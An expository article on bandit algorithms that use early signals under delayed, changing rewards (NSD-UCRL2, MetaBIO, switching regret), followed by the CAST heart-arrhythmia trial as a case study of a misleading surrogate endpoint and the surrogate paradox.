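The fixed window also limits the algorithm's performance. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) reports that fixed windows, scheduled restarts and gradual discounting of old data all lead to regret of order Γ^(1/3) · T^(2/3) at best, even when the designer knows the number of changes. The best possible rate for ordinary bandits without delay is √(ΓT). Vernade and colleagues conjectured that the optimal rate in their own setting is of order √((Γ + 1)KST) + D, but did not prove it. In the example with 100 million recommendations, the square-root term in the conjecture is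 about 0.6 million, while the corresponding term in the proven bound is about 3.4 million without its logarithm.

Methods that reach the square-root rate determine automatically when to discard old data. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, runs copies of an ordinary algorithm over periods of different lengths and restarts when the rewards no longer fit the copies' predictions. It doesn't need to know the number of changes in advance. But its two tests are so cautious that they rarely detect a change. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that, even with only two actions, a run would have to last at least 143 billion rounds before either test could detect one. In any shorter run, MASTER restarts more or less at random.

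*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more practical design for problems without delay. It tries a small set of actions at regular intervals, applies a standard statistical test for change to their rewards, and restarts the learner when the test detects a change. In simulations of 50,000 rounds and on nine real datasets, it did better than MASTER and the other methods tested.

None of these methods uses intermediate signals. A shop with late rewards could apply the same kind of test to signals, since in this model only the signal probabilities change and the shop sees signals immediately, so the delay would not slow detection. Vernade and colleagues suggested a combination like this as future work.

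### Simulations with three changes

To test the algorithm, the team simulated a problem with four actions and three signals, whose average rewards are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of signal 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of signal 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Probability of signal 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

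(The paper misprints the probability of signal 1 under action 3 as 0.8. The value here is the one that matches the action's expected reward of 0.28.)

Each run lasted 8,000 rounds. After rounds 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, the simulation shifted the sets of signal probabilities among the actions by a random number of places, so the best action changed every time. All results are averages over 50 runs.

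They first tried windows of 400, 800 and 2,000 rounds without any delay. With 400, the algorithm never settled on the best action and its regret grew steadily. With windows above about 1,000 rounds, the results varied much more from run to run, because the window often included data from before a change. They chose 800, which worked best. The formula for W gives about 1,045 if δ is 0.05, which is reasonably close.

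The size of the L1 ball explains why the short window failed. Each of the three inferior actions produces the best signal 10% of the time. If δ is 0.05, the algorithm must try each one about 36 times within the window before it can rule out that it always produces the best signal. Trying all three takes about 108 rounds per window, which is more than a quarter of a 400-round window but only about a seventh of an 800-round one.

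The main experiment used delays of 100, 500 and 1,000 rounds. The team compared NSD-UCRL2 with two algorithms that ignore the signals: UCB, a standard optimistic method that uses all past rewards, and a version of UCB with a sliding window of 800 rounds. They also included a version of UCB that was given the time of each change and restarted then, but still received its rewards late.

At all three delays, NSD-UCRL2 had lower regret than both ordinary signal-agnostic algorithms. A variant that samples plausible values of p and θ at random, instead of taking optimistic ones, also had lower regret than both. The regret of the signal-agnostic algorithms grew in proportion to time. The regret of the version that knew when the changes occurred also grew in proportion to time at the longer delays.

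A rough calculation shows why knowing the change points wasn't enough. With a delay of 1,000, the first half of each 2,000-round stretch passes before any reward from that stretch arrives. A learner choosing at random loses 0.265 per round on average, or about 1,060 over the 4,000 rounds without relevant rewards. NSD-UCRL2 lacks rewards only in the first 1,000 rounds of the run, where it would lose about 265 at that rate. It also loses some reward after each change while its window refills.

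The gain is larger than the bounds would suggest, given that there were only as many changes as signals (three of each). In this simulation every action produced every signal at least 10% of the time, so the worst case behind the factor S did not occur. The comparison may also favour NSD-UCRL2 somewhat, because the team chose the window of 800 for that algorithm and used the same window for the signal-agnostic algorithm.

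### A related method in advertising

The simulations followed the model exactly, so they could not show whether real data can be divided in this way. Some evidence comes from a deployed advertising system that makes a related division. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, predict whether a click on an advertisement in the video app Kwai will lead to a purchase or other conversion within a long period. They split the early conversion rate into two factors:

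early rate = long-term rate × share of eventual conversions that come early.

Suppose 40% of customers who buy within 30 days of clicking do so on the first day. If 2% of today's clicks lead to a purchase within a day, the system can divide 2% by 40% to infer a 30-day rate of 5%. It uses recent clicks to update the long-term rate, which may change from day to day. It uses late purchases only to update its estimate of how long customers take to buy, which it assumes is stable within groups of similar clicks. Like Yang and Zhan, the team therefore holds fixed the probability of the early signal given the outcome, whereas NSD-UCRL2 relies on the probability of the outcome given the signal.

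Even the stable part can be misestimated when traffic changes. If traffic has doubled in the past week, many of today's purchases will follow recent clicks, and customers will seem to be buying faster. Li and colleagues correct for this by weighting each period by the number of purchases they expected from its clicks. In an online experiment, the method increased conversions by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, and Kwai then used it for all its traffic. The result supports combining fresh partial data with late complete data for prediction. The method doesn't choose which advertisements to explore, so the experiment doesn't test the bandit part of the problem.

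### When some rewards bypass the signal

Vernade and colleagues also tested what happens when the surrogacy assumption fails. In a fraction α of rounds, the simulation produced a random signal, and the reward depended directly on the action, with an average of μ(a). In the remaining rounds, the original model applied. The expected reward of action a is then

α · μ(a) + (1 − α) · ρ(a).

They began with only actions 1 and 2, with no delay and no changes. In the favourable case, μ is 0.9 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so action 1 is best whatever the value of α. NSD-UCRL2 learned this, though its regret was somewhat higher at α = 0.3 than when the assumption held more closely.

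In the unfavourable case, μ is 0.1 for action 1 and 0.9 for action 2. The two actions are equally good when action 1's advantage through the signals equals action 2's advantage outside them. This happens when 0.28 × (1 − α) = 0.8 × α, which gives α of about 0.26.

| Share of rewards that bypass the signal, α | Expected reward, action 1 | Expected reward, action 2 | Result for NSD-UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
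| 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.468 | About as good as UCB |
| 0.3 | 0.520 | 0.564 | Fails, while UCB learns |

At α = 0.1, the assumption is false, but the signals still indicate the best action. At α = 0.3, action 2 is better, but NSD-UCRL2 keeps choosing action 1.

More data would not have corrected this. If the algorithm has mostly used action 1, the average reward it has recorded is about 0.69 after signal 1, 0.22 after signal 2 and 0.14 after signal 3. Action 2 produces these signals with probabilities 0.17, 0.66 and 0.17 once the random signals are included, so the algorithm estimates its value at about 0.29, when the true value is 0.564. If the algorithm has mostly used action 2, the recorded averages are about 0.86, 0.48 and 0.61, and it estimates the value of action 1 at about 0.75, well above the true value of 0.52. Either way, the estimates favour action 1, and the algorithm keeps losing 0.044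 in reward per round. It has no item-specific correction like the one in Mann and colleagues' residual forecaster, so a reward for action 2 changes only the shared estimate of θ.

The team then restored all four actions, the three changes and a delay of 500 rounds. They set μ to 0.9 for action 4 and 0.1 for the others, and shifted these values along with the signal probabilities at each change. At α = 0.1, NSD-UCRL2 did much better than UCB, with or without a window, and it still learned fairly quickly at α = 0.3. At α = 0.5, none of the three algorithms solved the problem.

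The success at 0.3 is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem, because in this version the best action doesn't switch from 1 to 4 until α reaches about 0.31. At 0.3, action 1 is still narrowly ahead, 0.520 to 0.508, so the signals favour the right action. At 0.5, action 4 is clearly better, with 0.62 against 0.40. The same share of bypassing rewards caused failure with two actions but not with four because it reversed the ranking only with two. A designer therefore needs to know whether the effects outside the signals are large enough to change which action is best, which can't be determined from how often the assumption fails.

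A learner can check for this as rewards arrive. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, studied the same assumption in a stationary setting without delay. They prove that when the assumption fails, an algorithm that relies on it can lose at least 1/120 per round indefinitely, even if it is given the exact signal probabilities. Their alternative starts by relying on the signals but also keeps a direct average of each action's rewards. If the two estimates of an action's value differ by more than sampling error allows, it permanently switches to UCB. In the two-action example, it would compare a signal-based estimate of 0.29 with a direct average near 0.56, and about a hundred uses of action 2 would make the difference fairly clear.

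With this protection, regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than order T^(3/4) when the assumption fails, which is worse than the √T rate of plain UCB. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can match the best possible worst-case rate and still gain the full benefit of signals whenever the assumption holds.

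## Which kinds of change early signals can and cannot cope with

NSD-UCRL2 allows for changing tastes, but it assumes that a save predicts reading as well today as it did last year. Esposito and colleagues analysed what happens without that assumption. They also let tastes change in any pattern, whereas Vernade and colleagues had assumed a few abrupt changes separated by long stable periods.

### Four combinations

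Esposito and colleagues keep the earlier model's two steps, from action to signal and from signal to outcome, but measure losses instead of rewards, from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. Either step can be stochastic, following fixed probabilities that the learner doesn't know, or adversarial, following any pattern. "Adversarial" refers to an imagined opponent who knows the algorithm and fixes the whole sequence of events before the run to make the algorithm do badly. A guarantee that holds against this opponent also holds for fashions, seasons and sudden shocks.

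Surrogacy holds in every combination, because the loss in a given round depends only on the signal. An adversarial step from signal to loss breaks comparability, because it can change what the signal means in every round. The one-tap save button in the earlier example changed the meaning of a save only once.

The paper compares the combinations by their minimax regret, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee across all environments of the given kind. With K actions, S signals and T rounds, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it reports these rates:

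| | Signal to loss: stochastic | Signal to loss: adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| **Action to signal: stochastic** | √((K + min{S, D})T) | √((K + D)T) |
| **Action to signal: adversarial** | √((K + min{S, D})T) | √((K + D)T) |

The two rows are the same, so only the link from signal to loss affects the rate. When this link is adversarial, signals don't improve the guarantee, because a learner that ignores them can already guarantee √((K + D)T). With 8 actions, four signals, a delay of 100 and 10,000 rounds, the rate is about 1,040 for an adversarial link and about 350 for a stochastic one.

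The table's rate for two stochastic steps is not the best possible for long runs. When both steps are stochastic, each action has a fixed average loss, and Joulani and colleagues had shown that delay then adds only a fixed amount of regret, even without signals. The only lower bound Esposito and colleagues prove for this combination is √(KT). Signals matter most when tastes change but the link from signal to loss does not, which is the case Vernade and colleagues studied.

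### Replacing late losses with estimates

The better rate comes from MetaBIO, the method already described. If MetaBIO has recorded at least D losses for the observed signal, it immediately gives an estimated loss to its base learner, an ordinary algorithm for delayed bandits. Otherwise it waits for the actual loss, then passes on an estimate that includes it.

The threshold is D because at most D losses can be outstanding at any time. Once D losses have arrived for a signal, the learner has at least half the losses it would have had without delay, so its estimate is nearly as accurate. For the high-probability guarantee, MetaBIO also subtracts a margin of √(ln(4ST/δ) / 2N), where N is the number of losses in the record and δ is a small error probability. In the example, with δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.27 after 100 losses and 0.09 after 1,000.

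For each signal, the base learner waits in at most 2D rounds, where D is the delay. The losses have arrived for fewer than D of these rounds and are outstanding for at most D. With four signals and a delay of 100, the learner waits in at most 800 of the 10,000 rounds, so the total delay is at most 80,000 rounds instead of about a million.

MetaBIO can cope with any pattern of change in tastes because it never estimates how likely an action is to produce a signal. A change in tastes affects the base learner only by changing the actions' losses. The base learner here is DAda-Exp3, which keeps a running total of each action's estimated losses and chooses at random, favouring actions with low totals. Its guarantee holds for losses that follow any pattern.

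With this method, errors in the estimates add regret of order √(ST), and the initial waiting adds a one-off amount of order D√S. Each is about 200 in the example, so the one-off amount, which the table leaves out, is not negligible in a run this short. The delay term in the guarantee for NSD-UCRL2 is larger, at S(D + 1). With 50 signals and a delay of 1,000, it is about 50,000, while D√S is about 7,000. Part of the heavy dependence on S that Vernade and colleagues reported is therefore avoidable, at least when the benchmark is a fixed action.

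### Deciding whether to use signals at all

MetaBIO is worth using only when there are fewer signals (S) than rounds of delay (D), because over T rounds, errors in its estimates add about √(ST) to its regret, while the delay adds about √(DT) to an ordinary learner's. A designer who doesn't know the delays in advance can't tell whether S is smaller than D.

MetaAdaBIO, a second algorithm from the same paper, starts with the base learner alone. In each round, it counts the losses still outstanding and adds the count to a running total, which measures the delay so far. It switches to MetaBIO when this total exceeds ST, ignoring constants and logarithms. By then, the delay has caused about as much extra loss as estimation errors would over a whole run. Switching at that point at most roughly doubles the extra loss, so the algorithm always stays within a constant factor of the better option. With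 a constant delay, the total after t rounds is about Dt, so the algorithm switches after a fraction S/D of the run, which is 400 rounds in the example. If S is at least D, it never switches.

The threshold in the proof is much higher. With its constants and δ = 0.05, the algorithm would never switch in the example. The delay would have to be about 280 rounds instead of 100 for it to switch even at the end of the run. The simulations used a lower threshold. The designer also has to supply the length of the run and the number of signals.

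### Why a changing link defeats the signals

Esposito and colleagues use an example with two signals to prove that signals can be useless. One action always produces signal 2, and all the others always produce signal 1. The learner already knows which action it chose, so the signal gives it no new information. Only the loss is uncertain, and it arrives D rounds later, so this is an ordinary delayed bandit problem with two actions. Earlier work had proved a lower bound of order √(DT) for such problems.

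A coin-tossing version shows where √(DT) comes from. The 10,000 rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100, and a coin toss at the start of each block decides which signal has a loss of 0 throughout the block and which has a loss of 1. With a delay of 100, the learner sees no losses from a block until the block is over, and earlier blocks don't help it predict the next toss. It therefore loses in half of all rounds on average, whatever it does. But the best fixed action in hindsight wins about 54 of the 100 tosses on average, by luck. That action therefore beats the learner by about four blocks, or 400 rounds, compared with a √(DT) of 1,000. If the signals had kept their meaning, the learner could have found the better one soon after the first losses arrived.

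The proof that many signals weaken the benefit uses a fixed link. It splits the signals equally between two actions and divides the run into blocks of S/2 rounds. Within a block, each action produces a different signal every round, and a single random draw sets the loss for all of one action's signals. If the block is no longer than the delay, the learner finishes it before seeing any of its losses. Knowing each signal's long-run average doesn't reveal the draw for the current block. The learner therefore faces 2T/S independent gambles, each worth S/2 rounds, so its regret is of order √(ST).

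This proof requires the losses of different signals in nearby rounds to be correlated, which slightly extends the original model. The bound on MetaBIO's expected regret still holds under this extension.

### Simulations with few and many signals

Each simulation lasted 10,000 rounds, and its results are averages over 20 runs. In a stationary problem with four actions and three signals, MetaBIO had much lower regret than DAda-Exp3 alone at delays of 50, 100 and 200 rounds.

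MetaBIO's advantage over DAda-Exp3 shrank as the number of signals grew. The team tested this with 8 actions, a delay of 100, and 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 signals. One good signal had an average loss of 0.2, and the other signals had a loss of 1. The best action always produced the good signal. The other actions produced it 60% of the time and otherwise produced a random bad signal, so each action's average loss did not depend on the number of signals.

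The threshold in MetaBIO helps explain this. Until a signal has been observed 100 times, the base learner has to wait for the actual loss whenever that signal appears. With four signals, each of the three bad ones follows about 13% of the uses of an inferior action, so it takes about 750 such uses to observe a given bad signal 100 times. With 12 signals, it takes about 2,750.

With 14 signals and a delay of only 4 rounds, MetaBIO did worse than DAda-Exp3, while MetaAdaBIO did not switch and matched DAda-Exp3. With three signals and a delay of 20 rounds, MetaAdaBIO did switch and soon performed in line with MetaBIO. Recording more kinds of behaviour may make surrogacy more plausible, but a shop that waits only a few rounds for its outcomes could do worse by using those signals as MetaBIO does.

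In the comparison with NSD-UCRL2 mentioned earlier, signal 1 had a loss of 0, and signals 2 and 3 a loss of 1. The intervals between changes became longer and longer, and the two environments had these probabilities:

| | Action 1 | Each of actions 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of signal 1, first environment | 0.06 | 0 |
| Probability of signal 1, second environment | 1 | 0.94 |

MetaBIO had lower regret than both NSD-UCRL2 and UCB1, a version of UCB without a window. The regret of those two baselines varied widely from run to run.

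In this problem, action 1 is always best, by 0.06, and only the general level of success changes. A learner that averages old and new data can easily be misled, because an action it tried mostly in the good environment will look better than one it tried mostly in the bad one. The small gap also makes the problem harder for NSD-UCRL2, which needs roughly 8,000 uses of an action to detect a difference of 0.06, according to the formula for its margin on signal probabilities. A run has only 10,000 rounds, and there are three inferior actions to rule out. The result therefore shows only that MetaBIO copes better with large swings that affect all actions alike.

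### Drift of limited size

Few shops face a link that changes as much as the coin tosses. Baghi measures how far the average losses of the actions move while the learner waits, squares the largest movement for each round, and adds the squares to get a total, E. The unavoidable regret is then at least of order √(DE). If the losses move by 0.1 during each wait of D = 100 rounds, E is 100 over 10,000 rounds, and this lower bound is of order 100. For a link that can change without limit, the bound is of order 1,000. The lower bound falls in proportion to the size of the drift.

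An algorithm would have to exploit slow drift to achieve this lower figure. Baghi's own algorithm does not, and its guarantee still contains a term of order √(DT).

Bar-On and Mansour (2024), in *Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations*, give a guarantee that does improve with accurate early information. In their model, the learner receives a provisional loss at once and may receive corrections later. A shop could use last month's link to turn a save into a provisional loss, then correct it once the customer has had time to read. With K actions and T rounds, the regret is at most of order √(KT + Λ), up to logarithms, where Λ sums the error in each provisional loss over every round until it is corrected. If every error is 0.1 by their measure and the delay is 100, Λ is about 10T, instead of the 100T that errors of 1 would give. With 8 actions, this reduces the bound by a factor of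 about 2.4.

Two details limit what a shop could gain from this. For these values, the guarantee applies only to runs of more than 200 billion rounds, although a modified version covers shorter runs but ignores late corrections. The measure also counts each error separately, so errors don't cancel. If half of the customers who save a book later read it, a forecast of 0.5 is right on average but wrong by 0.5 for every customer.

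Signals can also help with a drifting link by making each late outcome informative about several actions. Baghi assumes that the learner knows the fixed probability of every signal under every action, while the link from signal to loss may change in any way. This is the reverse of the assumption behind NSD-UCRL2. When a loss arrives, the algorithm attributes it to every action in proportion to how likely that action was to produce the signal.

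In Baghi's worked example, three actions produce a signal with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the learner chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The signal's overall probability is therefore 0.5. If the learner chooses action 1, sees the signal and later receives a loss of 1, it estimates the actions' losses as 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and 0. An ordinary learner would estimate 2 for action 1 and 0 for the others. Both methods are right on average, but spreading the loss across actions gives less noisy estimates when the actions produce similar signals.

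The number of actions then matters less than how much their signals differ. In a simulation with 200 items and six levels of engagement, pooling reduced regret by 68% at a delay of 10 rounds, 51% at 50 and 32% at 200, compared with a tuned method that ignored signals. The reduction shrinks with longer delays because pooling lowers the regret from having many items but not the regret from waiting. A shop would have to estimate the signal probabilities before using this method, and could not treat them as fixed if tastes were changing too.

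### When the best action changes

All of these guarantees compare the learner with the best fixed action, even in an adversarial environment. Switching regret instead compares it with the best sequence of actions that changes at most Γ times. To follow a changing best action, MetaBIO would need a base learner with a switching regret guarantee under delayed losses, which Esposito and colleagues did not have in 2023.

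When feedback arrives without delay, the problem is now largely solved. An older algorithm, EXP3.S, achieves the optimal regret rate of √((Γ + 1)KT), up to logarithms, but only if the designer tunes it to the right number of changes, Γ. *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves the same rate for every Γ at once, without knowing it. The algorithm starts with a slow-moving learner and keeps testing, over intervals of many lengths, whether some single action would have done better. When the tests add up to a large enough improvement, it restarts the learner at twice the speed. The result requires the sequence of losses to be fixed in advance. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can do this when the losses may depend on the learner's past choices, which may matter for a shop whose recommendations shape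 its customers' tastes.

Research on delay has advanced mainly for continuous decisions, such as setting a price, where the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the decision. *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (2023) extends guarantees against a changing benchmark to arbitrary delays. Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret*, prove a bound that depends on the total delay, which MetaBIO reduces. But their learner observes the slope of the loss at its decision, which for a shop choosing among books would amount to also learning how the books it didn't recommend would have done. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, also obtain a bound based on total delay and need only the loss of the chosen decision, but they compare the learner with a fixed decision.

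Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a choice among K actions where the best action changes over time. Rewards in their problem are scarce rather than delayed, because the learner can see only B of its T rewards but sees those immediately. Their regret bound is proportional to 1/B^(1/3), so it is about 4.6 times larger when the learner sees one reward in 100 than when it sees them all.

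Combining Zhang's algorithm with a much older technique gives a crude guarantee for a constant delay. The shop runs D + 1 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the loss from its last turn before its next one. Each copy handles T/(D + 1) rounds, and their regrets add up to a total of order √((D + 1)(Γ + 1)KT). In this bound, the delay multiplies both the number of actions and the number of changes. The guarantee isn't enough for MetaBIO, because the number of copies depends on the longest delay, and MetaBIO reduces the number of rounds that wait for their loss but not the longest delay.

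None of these results provides a learner that chooses among K actions, follows a changing best action, and loses less when fewer rounds have to wait. The question that Esposito and colleagues left open therefore appears unresolved as of late 2026.

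## Heart-rhythm drugs and the early signal that misled

Most bandit methods that use signals assume surrogacy, meaning that the action affects the outcome only through the signal. In the 1980s, the case for giving heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats depended on the same assumption. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), run by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested that assumption using survival as the outcome. Two of the drugs had suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

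### Why the signal looked reliable

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a registry record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, reports that about 8 to 15% of patients who recovered from a heart attack died in the following year. Around half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, had caused them.

The early signal was the ventricular premature beat, an extra beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers and shows up on a portable recorder. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats had a higher risk of sudden death. According to CDEK's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, a database record of an earlier trial, population studies had suggested that the beats contributed to this risk separately from heart damage. Several drugs were known to suppress the beats, so it seemed likely that they would save lives.

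Nobody had shown directly that suppressing premature beats reduced deaths. Several trials of drugs that suppress them had enrolled at least 100 patients each, and none had found a significant effect on mortality. The trials might have used the wrong drugs or too few patients, or suppression might not have mattered. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths, but they act on the heart in many other ways, so suppression may not have been the reason. The pilot study assigned 502 patients to one of four drugs or placebo for a year. It was too small to measure an effect on deaths, but it showed that a full trial was practical.

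### What the trial found

CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres. The patients had at least six premature heartbeats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, to see whether one of them suppressed the premature beats. By the end of March 1989, a drug had suppressed them in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%), and the investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. This design favoured the drugs, because it compared them with placebo only in patients whose signal had already improved on treatment.

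The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of 10 months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) estimates that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after one year, compared with 95% on placebo.

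Arrhythmia caused 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. They also increased deaths from other heart conditions, with 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths. Tracking more signals would probably not have warned them, because fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups.

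The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, in a second phase called CAST-II. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. The investigators stopped this phase early too. In the longer comparison, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) lists 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The clear harm from moricizine therefore came at the start of treatment, and a trial that began counting deaths and cardiac arrests later could have missed it.

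The results led to a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label, against using flecainide in patients with a previous heart attack and a weakened heart. *Preliminary report* had left open whether the results applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied them to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Evidence that a signal has failed in one group of patients can also be hard to apply to another.

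### Why correlation was not enough

A treatment can improve an early signal that strongly predicts the outcome and still do harm. Suppose patients on placebo live S more years, where S is an early test score, and patients on a drug live S − 3 more years. The score predicts survival perfectly within each group. But if the drug raises everyone's score by 2, it shortens their lives by a year.

In CAST itself, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for age, heart function and other measured differences. Easily suppressed beats were probably a sign of a healthier heart, but anyone looking only at which patients responded could have concluded that suppression was saving lives.

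The link between premature beats and death may also have been weaker in these patients than in earlier studies. Denes, Gillis and colleagues (1991), in *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia*, compared mortality with the frequency of premature beats, which averaged 133 an hour at the start of the trial. They found that mortality rose with frequency among patients on the drugs, but found no such relation among patients on placebo. With only 26 events in the placebo group, they could easily have missed a moderate relation. If there was no relation, suppressing the beats had little risk to remove. Comparability would also have failed, as well as surrogacy, because the trial had selected patients unlike those in the population studies.

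### Prentice's criterion

In the same month that the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for an intermediate signal that replaces the true outcome in a trial. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To put this into practice, Prentice required that patients with the same surrogate history up to a given time have the same rate of the true outcome at that time, whichever treatment they received.

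This is the surrogacy assumption of the bandit models, Y ⊥ A | S, without the background features. The treatment is the action A, the history of the surrogate is the signal S, and θ(s) is the death rate after signal s.

A treatment with no effect on the signal therefore has no effect on the outcome, because neither p(s|a) nor θ(s) then depends on the treatment. However, a treatment can change the signal without changing the outcome, either because the signal doesn't predict the outcome or because the treatment shifts patients between several signal levels in a way that leaves the total number of deaths unchanged.

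With only two levels, such as arrhythmia and no arrhythmia, effects can't cancel. If the criterion holds, the effect on the death rate is

[θ(arrhythmia) − θ(no arrhythmia)] × change in the share of patients with arrhythmia.

If the criterion holds and patients with arrhythmia have a higher risk of death than those without it, a drug that makes arrhythmia less common must reduce deaths. CAST found more deaths among patients given the drugs, so for a signal recorded this way, either the criterion failed or arrhythmia did not carry the higher risk in these patients.

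### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this kind of reversal a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the signal, and a better signal goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing the direction of both steps is therefore not enough to know the direction of the whole effect. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as an example and links the approval of such a drug to its effect on arrhythmia. Hormone therapy after the menopause is a similar case. It lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but a randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events.

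The simplest cause is an effect that bypasses the signal. In this invented example, a drug makes arrhythmia much less common but adds 6 percentage points to every patient's risk of death by another route:

| | Without the drug | With the drug, forecast | With the drug, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with arrhythmia | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk of death with arrhythmia | 10% | 10% | 16% |
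| Risk of death without arrhythmia | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| Overall death rate | 9% | 6% | 12% |

Based on the early signal, we would expect 30 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but there are 30 more. Arrhythmia raises the risk of death by 5 percentage points in both groups, so a doctor who studied either group alone would find the expected correlation between arrhythmia and death. Suppressing arrhythmia lowers that risk by 3 points, so the drug is worse than no treatment if it adds more than 3 points through effects that bypass arrhythmia. Rewards that bypassed the early signal similarly reversed the ranking of two actions in the simulations by Vernade and colleagues.

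Such a signal is tempting because detecting it takes far fewer patients and less time. About 15 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect the fall in arrhythmia. A trial would need about 1,600 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in deaths, and it would have to run long enough for the deaths to occur.

The paradox can also arise when the treatment acts only through the signal. Suppose a drug makes arrhythmia less common overall but more common among the patients for whom it is most dangerous. In 80% of patients the heart is robust, and the risk of death is 4% with or without arrhythmia. In the other 20% the heart is fragile, and the risk is 30% with arrhythmia and 5% without. Before treatment, half of each group has arrhythmia, and the overall death rate is 6.7%. The drug reduces the share with arrhythmia to 10% among robust patients but raises it to 80%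 among fragile ones. The overall share falls from 50% to 24%, so a forecast based on the signal gives a death rate of 5.4%, but the true rate is 8.2%. The forecast is wrong because fragility is a hidden feature that affects both the signal and the outcome. It would be right if doctors could record which patients were fragile and the forecast included this as a background feature.

Chen and colleagues showed that the paradox is possible even for signals that meet formal criteria for a surrogate. It can occur, for example, when a signal has several levels. Suppose the risk of death is 10% with high blood pressure, 4% with normal pressure and 12% with very low pressure, whatever the treatment. Without a drug, 60% of patients have high pressure, 38% normal and 2% very low, and 7.8% die. A drug changes these shares to 40%, 20% and 40%. Average pressure falls, and lower pressure was associated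 with lower mortality before treatment, but the death rate rises to 9.6%. A factored model that records all three levels would forecast this correctly, whereas an analyst who looked only at average pressure would expect fewer deaths.

### Judging a signal across many trials

A single trial gives limited support to a surrogate. To check Prentice's criterion, researchers need the deaths in each treatment group, so they have to complete the long trial that the signal was meant to replace. Even then, the result applies only to that treatment. Medical statisticians therefore check whether treatments' effects on the signal have predicted their effects on the outcome across many trials. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (Stijven and Gilbert, 2026) calls this approach the gold standard for evaluating surrogates.

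For each trial, the analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the signal, α, and on the true outcome, β. The main measure is the correlation between α and β across trials, often squared. Because these estimates contain sampling error, the analyst subtracts the average sampling variance within trials from the variance of the estimates across trials. If the estimates of β have a variance of 0.10 across trials and 0.04 of this is sampling error, the true effects have a variance of 0.06. The covariance between α and β needs the same kind of correction.

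This approach can work even when surrogacy fails, if it fails in the same way for every drug. Suppose every drug in a class added 6 points to the risk of death by a route other than arrhythmia, but the drugs suppressed arrhythmia by different amounts. Across trials, arrhythmia suppression would correlate perfectly with the change in deaths, and a line through the results would correctly predict that the drug in the table raises deaths by 3 points. The line would give the wrong prediction for a drug without the extra harm.

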